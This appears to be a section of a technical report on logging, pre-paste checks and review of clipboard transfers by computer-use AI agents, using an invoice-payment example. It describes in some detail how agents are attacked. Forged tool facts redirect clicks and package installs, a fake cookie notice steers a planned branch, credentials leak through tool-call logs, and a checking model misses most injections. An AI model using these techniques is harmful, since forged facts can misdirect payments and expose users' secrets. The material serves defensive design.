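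Recording changes to fields is therefore useful too. ABBYY's *Supported Log Events*, for software that analyses office tasks, lists separate events for copying text, pasting it and changing a field's value. If the account field changes and the log has no paste or typing that explains it, the harness can at least record a transfer with an unknown source.

A browser can record both the copy and the paste when content moves between two websites. Broadcom's *How-to include clipboard content in the activity logs* describes settings for an isolated browser that log both the copied and the pasted content, and warns that logging it may expose private information.

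Some operating-system tools record much less than their descriptions suggest. Fujitsu's clipboard log covers transfers between a virtual machine and the physical computer, but not within either one. If the agent runs in a virtual machine and copies the number from a PDF viewer to a browser there, the log doesn't record the transfer.

For the invoice example, it is probably best to record the steps and the clipboard through the harness, the PDF viewer through the accessibility interface, and the payment form through a browser extension. Action Logger and SmartRPA show that one log can combine events from several recorders. Neither paper tests whether the combined log detects wrong values.

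### Delayed data and private clipboards

Reading the clipboard can change what the harness records. Fingerprinting the contents forces the PDF viewer to produce any format it has delayed, which on Windows can raise the change counter and look like a second copy. The harness should therefore read the contents before it records the counter. It should also skip large formats that the payment form can't use, such as images, and list them as offered but unread.

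On X11 and Wayland, the harness and the browser request the data separately from the source application, so they could receive different data if it changes between requests or a hostile program owns the clipboard. A fingerprint taken before the paste is therefore weaker evidence there than on Windows. Reading the account field after the paste shows what the browser inserted.

Some programs also have their own clipboards. The text editor Vim, for example, normally stores copied text in internal registers and leaves the system clipboard unchanged. If the agent copies and pastes a number within such a program, the counter doesn't change, so the harness might label the copy as failed even though the right number arrived. The harness should use "stale" only if the pasted value matches the old clipboard contents, and "unknown" otherwise.

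A paste can also go unlogged if the agent pastes with a middle click on Linux, chooses an item from the clipboard history, or runs a script that sends Ctrl+V. The harness could still detect the new value in the payment form and search recent copies for it. A match suggests a source but doesn't prove it, since two documents may contain the same number.

### Values the model reads and retypes

If an agent reads 2041 7733 in a screenshot and types it, the log has no copy event to link to the typed value. The RPA logs have the same limit. In the published extract from the student task, the employee copied a full address ending in "Australia", pasted it into four fields and trimmed each one. The country field then changed to "Australia" without a paste. The software ignores such an edit because it can't trace the source. Leno and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses routines in which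 a person reads a value and types it elsewhere.

A log can link an agent's pastes to their sources somewhat more reliably than a person's, because the harness can record exactly which screenshots and text it sends to the model, while nobody can record everything an employee looks at. The harness could search that input for the typed value and list each place where it occurs. If 2041 7733 appears only on the invoice, the invoice is the likely source. If the number appears nowhere, the model may have misread a digit, calculated the value or made it up, so the transfer is worth checking. The search depends on recognising text in the screenshots correctly, so a failed search does not prove an error.

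The source is uncertain when the text matches in several places. In the 2020 paper, two different addresses contain the postcode 3207, and the software that infers the rules can't determine which one supplied it. An account number that appears both on the invoice and in an email is ambiguous in the same way, which matters if the email came from an attacker. The harness could prompt the model to name its source before it types. The log should store the answer as the model's statement, separate from what the harness observed, because the model can be wrong about where it read a number.

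Reworded values are the hardest to trace. If the invoice says "payment due within 30 days" and the agent enters a date, a text search won't connect the two. The 2021 software can discover some of these relationships by comparing many records. In its example, it infers from nine students that the form's student status is "Domestic" when the country is Australia and "International" otherwise. A single payment isn't enough to infer a rule. The log can record the invoice date, the payment terms and the date the agent entered, so that code or a reviewer can repeat the calculation. For a summary or a free-text message, the log can store the passages the model received and the text it wrote, but it can't show which passage produced which sentence.

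## How transfers could be checked before a paste and reviewed afterwards

A reviewer can learn from a transfer log that a payment went to the wrong account, but by then the money may be gone. The harness has most of the same information just before the agent presses Ctrl+V, when the transfer is still easy to stop. It can check each paste against fixed rules and ask a person about cases the rules don't settle.

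### Rules for source, destination and data

Each rule combines where the data came from, what kind of data it is and where the agent is about to put it. An office that pays invoices might start with these:

| Source | Data | Destination | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice in the payments folder | Account number that matches the supplier's record | Account field on the bank's site | Paste |
| Invoice in the payments folder | Account number that differs from the record, or has no record | Account field on the bank's site | Ask |
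| Password manager | Password | Anything except the sign-in page it belongs to | Block |
| Web page | Any text | Terminal | Block |
| Unknown | Any text | Any field on the bank's site | Ask |

The office keeps the supplier's record apart from the invoices and emails the agent reads, so an attacker who alters an invoice doesn't alter the record too. The harness applies the rules in ordinary code, so instructions hidden in a web page don't affect them. The rules must also cover `type` actions, because an agent that can't paste a number can still read and type it.

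Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), who study how to protect computer-use agents from hostile content, explain why such rules are hard to write for most actions. A click at given coordinates could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen. Ctrl+V is just as uninformative by itself, but the harness can read the clipboard and check which field has focus, and a rule can test both. If a program doesn't reveal which field has focus, the harness should treat the destination as unknown and ask.

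### Why a prompt that names only a click tells the user little

Many agents already ask for permission before they act. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can give little protection against agent data injection, in which an attacker writes text that the model mistakes for facts supplied by its own tools, such as the sender of an email or the identifier of a button. The text contains no order to disobey the user, so the agent continues the user's task using false facts.

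One of their attacks starts with a product review on a shopping site. Some browser agents give the model a text summary of the page in which every element has a number. The attacker's review includes a line that looks like part of this summary and gives a "Read More" button the number that belongs to "Buy Now". When the user asks for a summary of the reviews, the model tries to click "Read More", and the harness clicks "Buy Now".

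Claude in Chrome, one of three agents on which the attack worked, asked the user for permission to click on the site but didn't say which button it would click or why. A user who had asked for a summary of reviews had no reason to refuse.

A longer permission prompt doesn't help if the model writes it. In a second attack, a comment on a software project contained a forged reply from the project's maintainer that recommended a malicious package. Claude Code asked for permission to install the package "as suggested by maintainer". The user saw the exact command, along with the attacker's false claim that the maintainer had recommended the package.

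The same method could redirect the supplier's payment. Choi and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Claude, when connected to email, could attribute a message to the wrong person if its body contained a forged second email. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the account number in the supplier's latest email, and an attacker has sent such a message containing the number 6612 9056. The agent copies the number exactly and nothing changes it on the clipboard, so a log would label the transfer as matched. A prompt written by the model would describe the number as the supplier's new account.

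A more useful prompt for this payment would show:

- **Payment:** €1,840.00 to the supplier
- **Account about to be entered:** 6612 9056
- **Account on record:** 2041 7733
- **Copied from:** an email, with the sender's address as the mail program recorded it
- **Destination:** the bank's web address and the field "Account number"

The harness has to fill in these lines from its own readings, never from the model's description. For a password, it should show the name of the stored secret and the destination, but not the secret's value.

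The approval prompt must appear outside the agent's desktop, or the agent could click "Approve" itself. The approval must also apply to the exact contents. A person may take a minute to answer, and a clipper could replace the number in that time, so the harness should check the clipboard again after approval or put the approved value into the field directly.

If a person has to approve every transfer, then after several hundred correct account numbers they will probably approve the next one without reading it. This is a bigger problem than the time spent on approvals, which would be little more than three hours a year for an office with 1,200 transfers at ten seconds each. The rules in the table are meant to limit prompts to cases where something differs from the record.

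The harness also cannot rely on another model to decide when to ask a person. Choi and colleagues tested a checking model that compared the agent's actions with the user's request. It let 94 of 108 data injections through and referred 14 to a person, but gave the right reason for only one of those 14. This attack is hard to notice because the agent's actions do fit the request.

Defences that restrict or label the data worked better in the same tests, which used GPT-5.2 in simulated office, banking and travel tasks. The figures are percentages.

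| Defence | Data injections that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1 | 86.5 |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7 | 83.3 |
| Policies on tool calls | 22.2 | 81.4 |
| Strict tracking of where data came from | 0 | 36.5 |

Attacks that used hidden instructions succeeded only 0.2 per cent of the time even with no added defence, so newer training against malicious instructions doesn't seem to protect against forged facts. Woohyuk Choi told The Hacker News, a security news site, that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack but that his team had not heard of a fix. According to the site, there were no known public reports of attackers using it.

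### Writing the plan before seeing the screen

A stricter defence keeps hostile content away from the model that chooses the actions. In a design that Foerster and colleagues presented in January 2026, a planner model receives the user's task and writes a complete program without seeing the screen. A second model looks at the screen while the program runs and answers questions such as where a button is or whether a sign-in page is open. Its answers can select a branch that the planner has already written, but they can't add a new action.

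Having a planner write the agent's program before the agent does anything should protect against the ClickFix page that worked on Claude. If the program for paying an invoice never opens a terminal, no text on a web page can make the agent open one. A person could also inspect the program before it runs.

The programs are long because the planner has to plan for every screen the agent might encounter. They average 213 lines and about 40 branches, and roughly half of the steps are fallbacks that a given run never uses.

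Foerster and colleagues report that the two-model design retains up to 57 per cent of a frontier model's performance, but that figure allows five attempts at each task, and the loss is larger with only one. Without protection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 OSWorld tasks in one attempt each, with a limit of 15 steps. With the two-model design, it solved 62 of those 109 (57 per cent) at least once in five attempts, and 31 (28 per cent) in a single attempt.

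An agent that pays invoices gets only one attempt, unless something can pick the right program out of five before any of them runs. The design suits a smaller model better. UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved 60 of 339 tasks alone. With the design, it solved 51 in one attempt and 77 in three. All these models date from 2025, and the results depended mostly on the planner, so a newer planner may lose less.

Manipulated data still gets through, because the program has to use what the second model reads. Foerster and colleagues call one form of this "branch steering". They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Because nearly every program for a browser task includes a step that finds and dismisses a cookie notice, the agent clicked the fake one and arrived at the attacker's page, following a route the planner had approved in advance.

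They then added two checks by other models. One compared the result with the page's code and flagged 6 of 10 attacks, but also wrongly flagged 4 of 17 harmless tasks. The other compared the result with the screenshot and flagged 5 of 10 attacks and 3 of 17 harmless tasks. The samples are small, but neither check is close to reliable enough for an office to use.

For the invoice, the program might contain the steps "find the account number" and "enter it in the account field". If the second model returns 6612 9056, the program pays the attacker without taking any unplanned action. Choi and colleagues measured this weakness in CaMeL, the earlier two-model system that Foerster's team built on. A quarter of their data injections succeeded when CaMeL ran without rules on data.

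CaMeL with strict tracking stopped all of them. It labels each value with its source, carries the label through every later step, and refuses actions that the label doesn't permit. A less strict version let 23.1 per cent through. Its software dropped the label whenever the second model extracted a value from a longer text, which the researchers reported as a bug. Copying from a PDF similarly loses the source, because the clipboard has no field for it.

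Strict tracking also cut the share of tasks completed from 86.5 to 36.5 per cent, which few offices would accept for a general assistant. The drop might be smaller for an agent that only pays invoices, because it moves a few known kinds of data to one website, but nobody seems to have tested that.

### Secrets in the log

Checks before a paste will miss some errors, so the office still needs a record to review. That record can leak sensitive data, because a logged call such as `copy_text` contains the copied text, which may be a password.

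*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* counts a credential written to the agent platform's log as a leak. Its benchmark includes 146 tasks on data that crosses a boundary, such as a credential that leaves the agent in an email or ends up in a file. The researchers put unique fake credentials in the agent's files, ran the task, and searched nine places where the credentials should not appear. One of these is the log in which the platform records every tool call with its arguments. OpenClaw and the two related platforms tested mask known types of credential on the screen but write them to the log in full.

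Attack success rates ranged from 4.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 on NemoClaw to 67.8 per cent for GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw. The table compares three models on OpenClaw and on SeClaw, a version with added protections. The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no credential leaked, and it gives more weight to more serious credentials.

| Model | OpenClaw: attacks that succeeded | OpenClaw: score | SeClaw: attacks that succeeded | SeClaw: score |
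|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 0.43 | 14.4% | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.5% | 0.35 | 50.0% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% | 0.67 | 17.1% | 0.94 |

Claude Opus 4.6's score of 0.67 on OpenClaw means that about a third of the credentials, by weight, leaked somewhere, even though its attack rate was very low. The log may account for some of these leaks, because it records a tool call's arguments even if the model leaves the credentials out of its reply. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke leaks, so none of these figures estimates how often secrets leak in ordinary work.

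In ten of the tasks, earlier work has left credentials in the log, and the user asks the agent to read recent entries and list the tool calls with their arguments. On SeClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.91 on these tasks and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.03. SeClaw records more of the session than OpenClaw. With a model that doesn't redact secrets itself, the extra recording made the leak worse.

### What to redact, who can read it and how long to keep it

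The harness should remove secrets before it writes a log entry, because deleting them later won't remove them from backups. Software that searches for known patterns can recognise many API keys, which often begin with a fixed prefix, but it can't recognise an ordinary password. The source and destination are more reliable signs. Anything that comes from the password manager or goes into a password field is a secret, whatever it looks like. The harness should also remove the password from screenshots if a page has revealed it.

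The agent should not be able to read its own log. The harness can store each entry outside the agent's session, where the agent's account has no access. This would have prevented the leak in those ten tasks, and also stops a compromised agent from deleting evidence. A person reviewing payments needs the payment entries but has no reason to see what the agent pasted into personal messages.

How long to keep an entry depends on its purpose. Screenshots and full contents are useful until somebody has reconciled the payment and the time for disputing it has passed. The source, destination, time and label reveal much less, so an office could keep them longer to see which suppliers' invoices or which forms repeatedly cause errors.

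### Why an ordinary hash doesn't hide a six-digit code

A fingerprint made with an ordinary hash function, a procedure anyone can run, protects a six-digit code even less than it protects an account number. There are only 1,000,000 such codes, so at ten million guesses a second, someone who obtains the log can find the right one in at most a tenth of a second.

A longer fingerprint doesn't help, because the attacker only has to search the possible codes. A random value stored with each entry, called a salt, stops the attacker from preparing one table for the whole log, but a million guesses are still enough to recover any entry. A deliberately slow hash that takes a tenth of a second would raise the worst case to about 28 hours on one processor. A one-time sign-in code will have expired by then, but a six-digit PIN may still be valid.

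A keyed fingerprint prevents this guessing only while the key stays secret, so the office should store the key apart from the log. Ideally, the key would be held in a service that compares values for authorised reviewers and limits how many comparisons they can make, because anyone who could submit unlimited guesses to the service would not need the key.

Equal values produce equal fingerprints under the same key. This lets a reviewer see that two payments went to the same account, but anyone else who reads the log can see it too. Changing the key every month limits these comparisons to values logged in the same month. Destroying an old key is a convenient way to retire that month's fingerprints, because they can't be used to test guesses without it.

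Partial redaction can make a hashed value easier to recover. If the log shows an account number as •••• 7733 beside an ordinary hash, an attacker has only 10,000 numbers to try.

### Reviewing 1,200 transfers, three of them wrong

The figures in this example are illustrative. An agent has made 1,200 transfers, and three of them delivered a wrong value. A reviewer who checks 60 at random has this chance of finding at least one error:

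1 − (1140/1200 × 1139/1199 × 1138/1198) ≈ 0.14

Each fraction is the chance that another of the three wrong transfers lies outside the sample. The reviewer would therefore miss all three about 86 per cent of the time. The reviewer would have to check 758 transfers to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong transfer.

A rule could instead flag suspicious transfers, such as those whose label is stale, replaced or unknown. If it catches all three errors and also flags 2 per cent of the 1,197 correct transfers, it produces 3 + 24 = 27 alerts, of which only 11 per cent are real errors. The reviewer still finds every error with less than half the work of checking the random sample. But a reviewer who gets used to false alerts may start closing alerts unread.

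Ranking the alerts by consequence changes which ones have to be reviewed first. Suppose 300 of the transfers put account numbers or amounts into the payment form, and the other 900 fill in references and notes. Two of the three errors are in the first group, and the false alarms are spread evenly.

| Group | Real errors | False alarms | Alerts | Share that are real | Time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
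| Account numbers and amounts | 2 | 6 | 8 | 25% | 40 minutes |
| References and notes | 1 | 18 | 19 | 5% | 95 minutes |

The office can hold the eight payments in the first group until somebody has checked them, and review the other 19 alerts at the end of the week. The total work still takes 135 minutes, but only 40 of those minutes delay a payment.

Within the first group, a less likely error may be worth checking first if more money is at stake. If the money can't be recovered, an alert with a 10 per cent chance of being right about a €40,000 payment represents an expected loss of €4,000, compared with €120 for an alert with a 60 per cent chance of being right about a €200 payment.

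It is optimistic to assume that the rule catches every error, because a rule based on clipboard changes would miss an agent that copied the customer number perfectly. The office should therefore still check some unflagged transfers at random, though finding no errors in the sample would not rule them out. If 50 of the 1,200 transfers were wrong, a random sample of 60 would miss all of them about 7 per cent of the time.

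### Full contents or redacted entries

The case against logging everything is that the log puts data that people deliberately kept apart in one place. Anyone who broke into the log would get account numbers, messages and perhaps passwords for every payment the agent had made. If the agent shares a session with an employee, the log would also record what the employee copies for private reasons.

The opposite objection is that a redacted log can't settle a dispute. If a supplier complains that it was never paid, a reviewer who sees that the agent pasted "[account number]" can't tell whether it was the right number.

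A keyed fingerprint resolves part of this conflict. The office can calculate the fingerprint of 2041 7733 with that month's key and see whether it matches the entry. If it doesn't, whoever holds the key can try all 100 million eight-digit numbers and recover the one the agent pasted. Because the key can reveal short values this way, the office should guard it like a decryption key. Long messages can't be recovered this way, because nobody could guess the text exactly, down to every space.

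The privacy objection seems weak for account numbers and amounts. The bank and the office's accounts already hold the same data, so an encrypted copy in the log adds little exposure, and the office can use it to answer the supplier's complaint directly. The objection is decisive for passwords, because settling a payment dispute never requires the text of a password. The log should record only the name of the secret, the site that received it and whether the sign-in worked.

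Messages are the hardest case. The sent message usually stays in the mail program, so the log can link to it and store a keyed fingerprint that shows whether anyone has changed it since. If the agent pasted text into a form that keeps no copy, the office must either store the text or accept that it may be unable to prove what the agent sent.
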